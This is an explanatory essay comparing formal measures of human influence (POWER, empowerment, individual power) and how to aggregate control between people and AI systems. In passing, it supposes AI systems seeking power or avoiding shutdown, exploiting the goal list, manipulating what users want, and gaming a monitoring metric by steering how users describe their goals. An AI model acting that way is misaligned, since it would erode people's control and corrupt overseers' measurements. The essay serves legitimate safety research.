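POWER's zero point is arbitrary, like the Celsius scale's. Turner shows that adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to POWER, and doubling every reward doubles it. When rewards are independent, a simple remedy is to subtract the score for having no choice. The resident then scores 0.3 with four temperatures to choose from, 0.167 with two and 0 with one.

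Going from 1,024 options to 512 lowers POWER by about 0.001, while going from two to one lowers it by 0.167. In bits, the two losses are equal.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits Markov decision processes better than empowerment does. Calculating empowerment requires choosing a number of steps, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose a worker can go to either of two offices but must return home after each visit. Starting from home, the worker has 1 bit of empowerment over any odd number of steps and none over any even number, so empowerment never settles on a long-run value. POWER at home is 0.588 with a discount factor of 0.9 and approaches 0.583 as the discount factor approaches 1.

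Empowerment can also miss control over what happens along the way. For example, two students might each choose one of two summer jobs and then enter one of two careers. The first student's job determines the career, while the second student can choose the two separately. Both students have 1 bit of empowerment over where they are after any given number of steps, from one upward. If γ is 0.5, which gives the summer and the whole career equal weight, the first student's POWER is 0.617 and the second's is 0.667.

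Turner and colleagues accept that a different version of empowerment might deal with these cases. If it measured control over the whole sequence of states, the first student would have 1 bit and the second would have 2.

POWER is also fairly easy to estimate when researchers have a complete model of the situation. They can draw reward functions at random, find the best policy for each and average the results. According to a bound in Turner's thesis, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, fewer than 20,000 draws are enough to be 95% sure that the error is below 0.01. The number of draws needed does not depend on how many states the model has, but finding each best policy takes longer in a larger model.

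### How far ahead to look

Suppose people who can choose among four lasting outcomes lose all control for 50 years, then get the same choice back. Turner's formula for such delays makes POWER a weighted average of the no-choice score and the score after the wait. If each step is a year, the later score has a weight of γ⁵⁰.

| Discount factor per year | Control never lost | Control lost for 50 years | Control lost forever |
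|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.500 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.500 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, losing control for 50 years looks almost the same as losing it forever, while with no discounting it looks like no loss at all. Turner proves more generally that if every state can reach every other with positive probability, POWER becomes equal in all states as discounting vanishes. This is because only the long-run average reward then matters, and an agent can reach the best part of the world from anywhere without the journey affecting that average.

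A measure with little discounting is partly suited to long-run influence because it separates permanent losses of control from temporary ones, the distinction that matters most for whether humanity can recover. But it can also hide terrible losses. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of regaining control each year, they would eventually succeed, after a million years on average, so POWER without discounting would show no loss.

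The discount factor can also change who has more POWER. Suppose one person can choose between two towns now, and another has to wait ten years but can then choose among four. The first person has more POWER if γ is below about 0.943, and the second does if γ is higher. Turner proves that in any finite model such reversals stop once γ is close enough to 1. But it's hard to know in advance how close γ must be, so it seems better to report POWER at several discount factors than to rely on one.

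### Which goals to average over

The main objection to POWER is that it depends on the distribution of goals. With independent uniform rewards, the new bus barely raises the traveller's POWER, from 0.675 to 0.677, if the traveller stays wherever they arrive. If instead one randomly chosen town is dangerous and worth 0 while the others are worth 1, the bus raises POWER from 0.9 to 0.933.

An uneven distribution of goals can make the measure count luck as power again. If every goal in the distribution is to keep the flat at 20 degrees, a neighbour whose flat is stuck at 20 has the maximum POWER of 1. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that some distributions give the most POWER to a dead end.

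They reply that some rankings hold for most distributions in a specific sense. They take any distribution of goals and consider every way of swapping the rewards between states. Suppose one resident is stuck at 20 degrees and another can choose 14 or 23. If the goal is 20 degrees, the first resident has more POWER. Swapping the rewards changes the goal to 14 or 23 degrees, and the second resident has more POWER in both of those cases, which is two of the three.

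Turner and colleagues prove that a state never loses this kind of vote if its options include a relabelled copy of the other state's options. This holds for every distribution with bounded rewards and every discount factor. They note, however, that some relabellings may be more likely than others, while the vote counts them all equally. For example, most people would rather have their flat at 20 degrees than at 14, so a relabelling that reverses this preference would probably be less likely.

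*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes this point against using the theorems to predict what AI agents will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, more ways of swapping the numbers would favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about how designers choose an AI system's goals. To predict what will happen, we need to know what those choices are likely to produce.

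A measure of human influence does not have to predict what anyone will do, so these objections weaken it less. But another of Thorstad's examples applies directly. He imagines replacing an AI agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. With independent rewards, four such states would give a POWER of 0.8, higher than that of the person who can live in either of two towns. By the same calculation, people confined to a virtual world with a thousand nearly identical entertainments would score 0.999.

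The obvious response is to give similar states similar rewards. If all the entertainments have the same reward, the score falls to 0.5. This also solves the red bus/blue bus problem. Someone who can take a train or a red bus has a POWER of 0.667. Adding a blue bus raises this to 0.75 if its reward is independent, but changes nothing if its reward always equals the red bus's. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but says that accepting it means giving up the counting argument behind the prediction that AI agents will avoid shutdown. Losing that argument is less of a problem for a measure of human influence, but someone has to decide which differences between states matter to people.

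Small disagreements about goals have a limited effect on POWER. Turner shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the distribution of goals changes POWER by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. A distance of 0.1 could still matter a great deal, since the resident's entire loss of control changed POWER by only 0.3.

### When no ranking is neutral

Tarsney shows that treating all outcomes alike isn't enough to avoid these judgements. His proof uses two options, which we can picture as lotteries that assign people to one of ten towns. In the first, each person can rule out one town and has an equal chance of going to each of the other nine. In the second, each person can pick a favourite, which is then three times as likely as any other town.

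| Goals | POWER if people can rule out one town | POWER if people can pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| One random town is worth 0, the others 1 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| One random town is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Each town has an independent uniform reward | 0.545 | 0.568 |

None of these distributions favours any particular town, yet which scheme gives people more POWER depends on the distribution used. Swapping rewards between towns doesn't settle this, because it leaves each distribution unchanged. Tarsney describes people with the first kind of goal as easy to please, since they mainly want to avoid a few bad outcomes, and people with the second kind as hard to please, since they mainly want a better chance of a few good ones.

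Tarsney asks which option an agent with unknown goals would be more likely to choose. He proves that no ranking of all possible options can always answer this without more information about the agent's goals. Set inclusion avoids the problem by leaving many pairs of options unranked. POWER ranks every pair, but only after someone has chosen the goals.

He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is at least as good as any other position for every goal. Near-absolute power is almost as good. If a person can reach any of the ten towns with 99% probability, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER is within 0.01 of the maximum, whatever the distribution of goals. Someone who is easy to please might still do slightly better by ruling out a town, but by at most 0.01.

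POWER is therefore most reliable when it compares near-absolute control with very little control. A gradual shift of influence from people to AI systems would mostly involve less extreme comparisons, such as people gaining some abilities while losing others. In those cases, the result could depend on whether people most want to prevent disasters or to achieve something rare.

### Perfect choices

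POWER describes what an agent could achieve by always choosing perfectly, but even a perfect chooser may sensibly give up some of it. Turner and colleagues give an example that works like a fork in a road. One road leads to a junction with three towns, and a shorter one leads directly to two of them. With independent uniform rewards and almost no discounting, the longer road gives a POWER of 0.75 and the shorter one 0.667. But two thirds of the time the best town is on the shorter road, and the longer road would then only delay the traveller. So a fall in someone's POWER may only mean that they are moving towards what they want.

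Real people do not choose perfectly, so POWER can greatly overstate what they can do. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where choosing the winning ticket is a possible action and so counts toward a person's POWER, even though nobody knows which ticket will win. Similarly, every safe has a combination that opens it, so the ability to open any safe would count toward a burglar's POWER, even if the burglar knew none of the combinations.

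To correct this, they define another version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. The right room has three possible outcomes, but two of them each require a specific action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and no discounting, an agent that always chooses the best action has a POWER of 0.75 in the right room and 0.667 in the left. An agent that has not found the two rare actions has only 0.5 in the right room, so it would do better in the left.

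The original measure gives 0.8 to the resident who can't read the panel's labels, the same as someone who can. With the same correction, the score falls to 0.5 if the resident presses buttons at random. The original measure would also show no loss if people stopped understanding the systems they rely on, as long as the right sequence of button presses still existed. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead starts from how well people can actually attain their goals.

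## Goal attainment, and how the three measures compare

The resident who can't read the panel's labels gets the temperature they want a quarter of the time. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure of power based on success rates like this one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and revised it in 2026. They calculate a person's probability of reaching each possible goal, then combine the results into a single number, measured in bits.

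### The chance of reaching a goal

Heitzig and Potham represent a goal as a set of states, namely all the states in which the person has what they want. "The flat is at 20 degrees" covers every state with that temperature, whatever else is happening in the building. A person's goal-attainment capability, C, is the discounted probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it:

- If the current state is already in the goal, C = 1.
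- If events have ended without reaching the goal, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average capability in the next state.

Suppose the boiler fails one hour in ten, and a resident who wants 23 degrees selects "high" every hour until it works. If γ is 0.99 per hour, then C = 0.99 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × C), which gives C = 0.989. The resident is certain to succeed eventually, so C is 0.011 below 1 only because of the delay.

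A goal counts as attained as soon as the resident reaches it, even if a controller turns the heating down a minute later. Measuring whether the resident can keep the flat warm all evening requires the description of each state to include what has happened so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the same change would cover goals about a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room.

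Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms about capability. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. More than one formula satisfies the axioms, so a 50% chance of success could count as 0.5 or as √0.5 (about 0.71) before discounting. Heitzig and Potham describe using the probability itself as a pragmatic choice, because it is the simplest formula that fits.

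### From many goals to one number

Individual power adds up the capabilities for every goal on a list, after raising each to an exponent ζ (zeta), and takes the logarithm:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

In 2025 the choice of the logarithm was, in Heitzig and Potham's words, "somewhat arbitrary". In 2026 they proved that seven axioms lead to this formula. Each part of it comes from different assumptions:

| Assumptions | What they force |
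|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Power rises smoothly with each capability. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation gives more power. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. | A sum over goals of some function of capability |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | The function curves upwards |
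| Multiplying every capability by the same factor, as an equal delay would, doesn't change which situation gives more power. | The function is a power of C, with an exponent above 1 |
| Power over two unconnected situations adds up. | The logarithm |

The assumption about delays rules out many functions that might seem reasonable. Suppose we used the average of C and C² instead of a pure power. Someone with one certain goal would score 1, and someone with two goals at 60% each would score 0.96. If the same delay halved every capability for both people, the scores would be 0.375 and 0.39, reversing the ranking. With C², the scores are 1 and 0.72 before the delay and 0.25 and 0.18 after it, so the ranking doesn't change.

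The measure uses a logarithm because the probabilities of achieving separate goals multiply. The resident's capability for "20 degrees with the lamp on" is their capability for 20 degrees multiplied by their capability for having the lamp on. The sum over all combinations of heat and light is therefore the sum for heat multiplied by the sum for light, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

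The exponent determines how much reliability matters. Suppose a panel has two buttons that reliably give 14 and 23 degrees. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so individual power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Now suppose one button gives 14 or 17 degrees at random and the other gives 20 or 23. The resident can get any one of these four temperatures half the time. The sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so individual power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, the sum would be 4 × 0.5 = 2, and both panels would score 1 bit.

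This penalty for unreliability also depends on the pragmatic choice about capability. If a 50% chance counted as 0.71, squaring it would give 0.5, and the random panel would also score 1 bit. The axioms alone therefore don't establish that a choice between two coin tosses is worth less than a choice between two certain outcomes.

Heitzig and Potham recommend an exponent of 2 mainly because of a symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If the k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 gives −log₂ k bits, which is equally far from zero. This symmetry is a convention, but the choice of exponent can change who ranks as more powerful. Suppose one person can attain a single goal for certain and another can attain any one of three goals with probability 0.6. Their sums are 1 and 1.08 with an exponent of 2, but 1 and 0.65 with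 an exponent of 3.

### Predictability without control

The three measures disagree most when outcomes are random or when people can't use the controls they have. In this table, the goals are the four possible temperatures an hour from now, the exponent is 2, and there is no discounting. POWER is calculated for a perfect chooser with independent uniform rewards.

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
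|---|---|---|---|
| Working panel with four temperatures | 2 bits | 0.800 | 2 bits |
| Two buttons, each with a certain outcome | 1 bit | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| Two buttons, each with two random outcomes | 1 bit | 0.617 | 0 bits |
| Flat stuck at 20 degrees | 0 bits | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Temperature random whatever the resident does | 0 bits | 0.500 | −2 bits |
| Working panel with unreadable labels | 2 bits | 0.800 | −2 bits |

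Of the three measures, only individual power reflects the problem with the labels. The resident attains each of the four goals a quarter of the time, so the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the base-2 logarithm of that is −2. A resident whose boiler picks temperatures at random has the same score, which seems right, because neither resident can get what they want on purpose.

The two-bit gap between a flat stuck at 20 degrees and one with a random temperature is harder to justify. Neither resident has any control, but the resident of the stuck flat scores higher because one of the four goals is certain to come true. Heitzig and Potham say that "nature" has all the power when the outcome is random, whereas nobody has any when it is fixed. But with this scoring, an AI system could raise a person's score by two bits just by making events predictable, without giving the person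 any choice.

In the full 2026 version, individual power can't be negative, because every state must belong to at least one goal and the current state therefore always counts as one goal attained. Heitzig and Potham leave this goal out of several of their examples, and the table does too.

### Mistakes and long menus

To calculate a capability, someone has to predict what the person would do if they had the goal. Heitzig and Potham let the user of the measure supply this prediction, and they suggest a model in which people sometimes act out of habit and sometimes choose deliberately but imperfectly. When a person chooses deliberately among k options and wants exactly one of them, the model gives the probability of picking the right one as:

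e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

The number β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the option they want. If e^β is 10, they are ten times as likely to pick that option as any one of the others.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
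| 4 | 77% | 1.24 bits | 2 bits |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 30 | 26% | 0.98 bits | 4.91 bits |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 bits | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps growing as the menu gets longer, while individual power peaks at nine options. Heitzig and Potham derive a general formula for the best length, k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which gives 9 when the exponent ζ is 2 and e^β is 10. The exact figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the formula assumes that β doesn't depend on how long or how clear the menu is. A well-organised menu of 100 items can be easier to use than a confusing menu of ten.

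The same approach can show the value of a confirmation step. Suppose a person wants an AI system to do either A or B, but answers its question wrongly one time in ten. If the system acts on the first answer, the person's capability for each goal is 0.891, using a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the system asks them to confirm and starts again when the two answers differ, they rarely get the wrong result, and their capability rises to 0.964 despite the delay. With an exponent of 2, their individual power rises from 0.67 to 0.89 bits. Asking for a second confirmation lowers their power slightly, to 0.88 bits, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of catching the few remaining mistakes.

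People's beliefs also affect these predictions. In the 2025 version, people expect the AI system to take the worst action that it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it rewards the system for making clear commitments, and they say it isn't meant to be realistic. That may be sensible for designing an AI system, but a model that overestimates how well people understand the systems around them will also overestimate people's power. They warn that an AI system's model of the world could become "convenient" but inaccurate in this way.

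### Who chooses the goals

The axioms determine how to combine capabilities across a list of goals, but not which goals belong on the list. The example of the traveller who could ask for town A, B or C, and reached the chosen one 80% of the time, shows how much this choice matters. The new bus never goes to C. One list contains only three goals, which are being in A, being in B and being in C. A longer list adds the goals of avoiding each town.

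| Situation | Three goals | Six goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new bus | 0.94 bits | 2.12 bits |
| With the new bus | 0.94 bits | 2.18 bits |
| Stuck in town A | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

With three goals, individual power misses the benefit of the bus, as empowerment did. Adding the goals of avoidance fixes this, because the bus lets the traveller avoid C for certain instead of 90% of the time. But it also gives 1.58 bits to someone who can never leave A, because being in A means avoiding both B and C. That person attains three goals without having any choice, so individual power can count luck as power when goals overlap.

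Near-duplicates are a problem here too, since listing the red bus and the blue bus as separate goals increases a bus passenger's score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the measure when some goals have many more variations than others or are much broader, and that this leaves room for manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an AI system told to maximise individual power could exploit the choice of list.

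Heitzig and Potham expect developers to derive the list from language models' general knowledge of human goals, so nobody would need data on what a particular person wants. They also suggest a version without a separate list, in which every possible state is a goal. The choice of goals then depends on how the world is described, and including the 64 colours of the panel's display in that description could again add six bits.

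One experiment tested the measure on a small grid, with every open square as a possible goal. A simulated person was behind a locked door, and a robot that didn't know where the person wanted to go learned to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour, but choosing the goals is unusually easy on a grid, where each square is an obvious candidate.

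A fixed list also can't show whether someone has changed what a person wants. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's goals are partly undetermined and open to manipulation, and that nobody has found a principled way to tell manipulation from good advice. If an AI system talked the resident into wanting 17 degrees, individual power would stay at 2 bits, because it covers all four temperatures, regardless of which one the resident wants.

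### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Empowerment makes no reference to goals, while individual power depends on them entirely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected the two through a quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose a resident has one of N possible goals, all equally likely, and a stranger sees only what happens to the temperature. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the stranger learns about the resident's goal:

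I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the goal, and ξ (xi) is the sequence of states that follows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ 𝔈

- **B** is a floor calculated from individual power.
- **I(G; ξ)** is goal revelation.
- **I(A → ξ)** is the information that the person's actions carry to events as they pursue their various goals, which is a form of effective empowerment.
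- **𝔈** is empowerment.

Effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

Goal revelation can't exceed effective empowerment, because the goal affects events only through the person's actions. This part of the proof assumes that the AI system has no other access to the goal. If the system had read the resident's diary, it could set the temperature to match the resident's wishes without the resident touching the panel.

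The floor comes from a simple way of guessing. The stranger waits to see which goal comes true and guesses that this is the one the person wanted. If the person usually attains their goals, the guess is usually right. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a minimum amount of information:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I/N

Here e is the largest possible chance of a wrong guess, and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The formula applies when individual power is at least zero, and when it is negative, the floor is zero. The formula also requires that no two goals can come true at once.

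In the flat whose boiler fails one hour in ten, the resident can get 14 degrees for certain and each of the other three temperatures 90% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, so e is 1 − 3.43/4 = 0.1425, and the floor is 1.18 bits. Goal revelation, effective empowerment and empowerment are all 1.63 bits. Individual power is log₂ 3.43 = 1.78 bits. This is higher than empowerment, so individual power is not a lower bound on anything in the chain until the formula converts it into B.

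In this example, the resident's choices use almost all of the available capacity, but people's choices usually use less. Events can reveal at most log₂ N bits about which of N goals someone has, however much influence the person has over other things. People may also behave the same way for different reasons. A voter may have any one of a hundred political goals, but a vote between two parties can reveal at most one bit about which. And people sometimes act at random, which affects events without revealing anything about their goals.

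The chain's guarantees run in only one direction. When individual power is high, events must reveal a lot about people's goals and people must have a lot of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that either of the other two measures is high. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved this with examples.

### Nine bits of useless influence

Suppose a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to act. The hall also has seven wall switches, which don't affect the rooms. An AI system can either keep the doors shut and let the switches work, or open the doors and disable the switches.

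With the switches working, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps. That makes 8³ = 512 different sequences of events, so empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| What the AI system allows | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
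|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Doors only | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

A system that maximised empowerment would shut the doors. Adding switches or steps makes the difference as large as we like. The person could use the switches to signal which room they wanted, but this would reveal at most 2 bits and still wouldn't open a door.

POWER can be wrong in the same way. This happens if each combination of location and switch positions has an independent uniform reward, and the person can keep choosing indefinitely with almost no discounting. The switches then give access to 128 lasting states, for a POWER of 0.992, while the open doors give access to five, counting the hall, for a POWER of 0.833.

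Individual power gets this case right only because its list of goals includes the four rooms but not the switches. If every state were a goal, as in the version without a separate list, the person could reach 64 arrangements of the switches within three steps and would have 6 bits of power, compared with 2.32 bits with the doors open. Empowerment would also be higher with the doors open if it were based only on which room the person was in. So the example is strong evidence for deciding which outcomes matter before measuring influence, but weaker evidence that individual power is better than empowerment once that has been decided.

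### Buttons that do the wrong thing

The other example separates goal revelation from attainment. A person has one of two goals and presses the matching button. The button works 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the same failure occurs whichever button the person pressed. An observer learns the person's goal whenever the button works, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that each button produces the other's outcome. The person still presses the button labeled with their goal.

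| Wiring | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal | Floor B (exponent of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap still learns as much as before about what the person wanted, since it is always the opposite of what they got, even though the person never succeeds. No measure based on mutual information alone can detect the swap, because relabelling the outcomes doesn't change how much they depend on the goal. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention, Siddharth Reddy and two colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2022 with software that helps people use a device. Randomly shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry.

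The swap matters less the faster the person learns. With only two buttons, most people would notice after a few tries and press the other one, which would restore their capability to 90%. Empowerment, which is 0.9 bits under either wiring, fairly describes what they could do after learning, while individual power describes what they can do with the understanding the model assigns them. The difference would last much longer if feedback were rare, as with a government programme whose results take years to appear, or if the wiring kept changing.

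### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person could choose among eight actions, each of which could lead to any of five outcomes with random probabilities. The goals were the five outcomes, and for each goal the person always picked the action most likely to achieve it. The exponent was 1.

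On average, the states had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and the floor was 0.274 bits. A goal chosen from five carries 2.32 bits, so events revealed about a fifth of that information. Most of the rest was lost to randomness in the outcomes. In a third of the states, two or more goals also required the same action, so no observer could have told them apart.

They then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

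| Measures compared | Average tau | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% of environments |
| Goal revelation and the floor from individual power | 0.62 | 41.8% of environments |
| Empowerment and the floor from individual power | 0.58 | Not reported |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.58 means that two measures agree on the order of about 79% of pairs, and a tau of 0.75 means about 88%. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated rankings would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so the agreement on the best state is better than it sounds when Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as close to a coin flip. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor was in the top tenth for goal revelation in 88% of environments.

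Agreement was lower in larger environments. The tau between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three goals and four actions, and 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. The real world has far more of both. The simulation's design also favours agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say. Every outcome is somebody's possible goal, so there are no useless switches, and no button does the opposite of what the person expects. The results suggest that empowerment is a reasonable stand-in for goal attainment when neither problem is present, but they can't show how often these problems occur in practice.

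### A floor from interaction logs

Calculating individual power requires knowing how people would do at goals they don't have, and records of their behaviour can't show this directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived another floor on goal revelation, which allows goals to overlap and needs only two numbers. One is p, the share of interactions in which people get what they wanted. The other is q, the share in which they would get it by chance, if what happened had nothing to do with their goal:

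I(G; ξ) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

For example, suppose each user of an AI assistant has one of 20 goals, all equally common. In the logs, 80% of sessions achieve the user's goal. An average session achieves five of the 20 goals, whether or not the user wanted them, so a goal picked at random would be achieved 25% of the time. The floor is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.75) = 0.96 bits. If users succeeded only 25% of the time, the same as chance, the floor would be zero.

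This is a floor on how much events reveal about people's goals, and it can be high even when people have little control. Suppose another assistant achieves 15 of the 20 goals in an average session but achieves the user's own goal only 20% of the time, when chance would give 75%. The formula again gives 0.96 bits. What happens depends on what users want, but in a way that makes them less likely to get it. Anyone using this floor should also check that p is higher than q.

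Even a success rate well above chance doesn't prove that users are in control, because the formula requires no assumption about how the goal comes to affect the outcome. An assistant that used people's past behaviour to guess what they wanted, and ignored everything they told it, could have an 80% success rate. Its users would have no way to correct it when it guessed wrong.

The logs must also reliably record what each user wanted, which is hard if people form their goals while talking to the assistant. The calculation assumes that every goal on the list is equally common, which won't be true of real users' goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor an AI system but advise against training a system to increase it, because that would corrupt the measurement. For example, a system could raise its success rate by encouraging users to describe their goals in terms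 of whatever it was about to do.

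## Adding individual control into a share for humanity

To find a group's share of the world's money, we add up what its members own and divide by the total. When people control separate things, such as the heating in their own flats, we can treat control similarly, by adding up everyone's bits and comparing the sum with the figure for AI systems. Adding is less reliable for shared outcomes, such as a government's policy or the use of a new technology, because they depend on many people at once.

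### Two switches and one light

Suppose two people have one switch each, and both switches affect the same light. The wiring follows one of three rules:

- **AND:** the light is on only if both switches are up.
- **OR:** the light is on if at least one switch is up.
- **XOR:** the light is on if exactly one switch is up, as with many staircase lamps.

Together, the two people can turn the light on or off under any of these rules, so they always have 1 bit of joint control.

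To calculate one person's empowerment, suppose the other switch is up half the time at random and the person can't see it. Under AND, putting their own switch down always keeps the light off, while putting it up turns the light on half the time. Engineers call this a Z-channel, a line on which one of the two inputs is reliable and the other sometimes fails. *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (2010) gives its capacity as:

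C = log₂[1 + (1 − p) × p^(p/(1 − p))]

Here p is the chance that the unreliable input fails. When p is ½, the capacity is log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits for AND and, by symmetry, for OR. It is zero for XOR, as with the staircase lamp when the neighbour flips their switch half the time.

| One person's control | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, with the other switch random and unseen | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
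| Chance that flipping their switch changes the light | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| What they can guarantee alone | Light off | Light on | Nothing |
| Empowerment of both people together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two people's empowerment adds up to 0.64 bits under either AND or OR, and to zero under XOR. The sum can also exceed the joint amount. If each person leaves their switch up nine times in ten, each has 0.76 bits of empowerment under AND, for a total of 1.53. Each figure treats the other person's habit as fixed, so the sum counts some control over the light twice.

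Even the ranking of the three rules depends on how we treat the other person. If they act at random and unseen, XOR gives the least control. If each person can see the other's switch before acting, XOR gives the most, because a person can always change the light under XOR but only half the time under AND or OR. If the other person cooperates fully, all three rules give 1 bit. If the other person is hostile and moves last, XOR gives no control, even though flipping either switch always changes the light.

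Guaranteed control is what an agent can secure whatever the others do. *Beyond Ability* (2026) defines it formally for groups. A group can enforce a set of outcomes if its members have a joint strategy that always leads to an outcome in that set, whatever everyone else does. If one group can enforce X and a separate group can enforce Y, the two groups together can enforce both at once. So separate groups can never guarantee incompatible outcomes. For example, if people can guarantee that a power station stays off, AI systems can't guarantee that it stays on.

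This prevents double counting, since the bits that separate groups can guarantee never add up to more than the groups can guarantee together. But they can add up to much less. With the two switches, neither person alone can guarantee more than one state of the light, so neither has a guaranteed choice and the sum is zero under all three rules.

### What percentages hide

We could make the individual figures add up to 100% by dividing each one by their sum. But like the Banzhaf index, the results would show only how control is distributed, not how much there is.

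Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, therefore measured the power of a whole body separately from the power of its members. He found that the rules of the UN Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it reduced its power further. The original Council had 11 members and needed seven votes to act, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes, or 2.8%, would have let it act. After the Council grew to 15 members and required nine votes, the figure was 848 out of 32,768, or 2.6%. The members' shares of power add up to 100% in both cases, so their sum does not show this decline.

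The same problem would affect a share for humanity. Suppose people have 6 bits of control and AI systems have 2, so people's share is 75%. If both amounts fall by half, people's share is still 75%, even though they have lost half their control. If people's control instead rises to 8 bits and AI systems' to 24, people's share falls to 25%, even though they can do more than before. That might still be dangerous if AI systems could use their new abilities to take control from people later, but the percentage doesn't show whether they could.

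The share also depends on the unit. Six bits and 2 bits correspond to 64 and 4 options, so people's share is 75% in bits but 94% in options. Money doesn't have this problem, because converting dollars to euros leaves everyone's share the same.

### Dividing up joint control

Another approach starts with the joint amount and divides it among the people who produce it. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s. If the participants join a group one at a time, each gets credit for how much their arrival increases what the group can do. A participant's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining. These averages add up to the joint amount. Someone who never adds anything gets zero, and people who contribute equally get equal credit.

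Under AND, with the other switch random, the first person to join adds 0.32 bits and the second adds 0.68. Under XOR, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1 bit. Averaged over the two joining orders, each person gets half a bit under either rule. The credits now add up correctly, but they no longer differ between the three rules.

The method also requires a figure for what every possible group could do without the others, and this figure depends on how the others behave. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) contrasts a pessimistic approach, in which a group must succeed whatever outsiders do, with an optimistic one, in which it need only succeed under one of the ways outsiders might organise themselves.

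This choice can change the shares considerably. Suppose a light is on only if a person and at least one of two AI systems have their switches up.

| Assumption about outsiders | Person's share | Each AI system's share |
|---|---|---|
| They might do anything, so only guaranteed control counts | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| They act at random | 72.9% | 13.5% |
| They cooperate | 33.3% | 33.3% |

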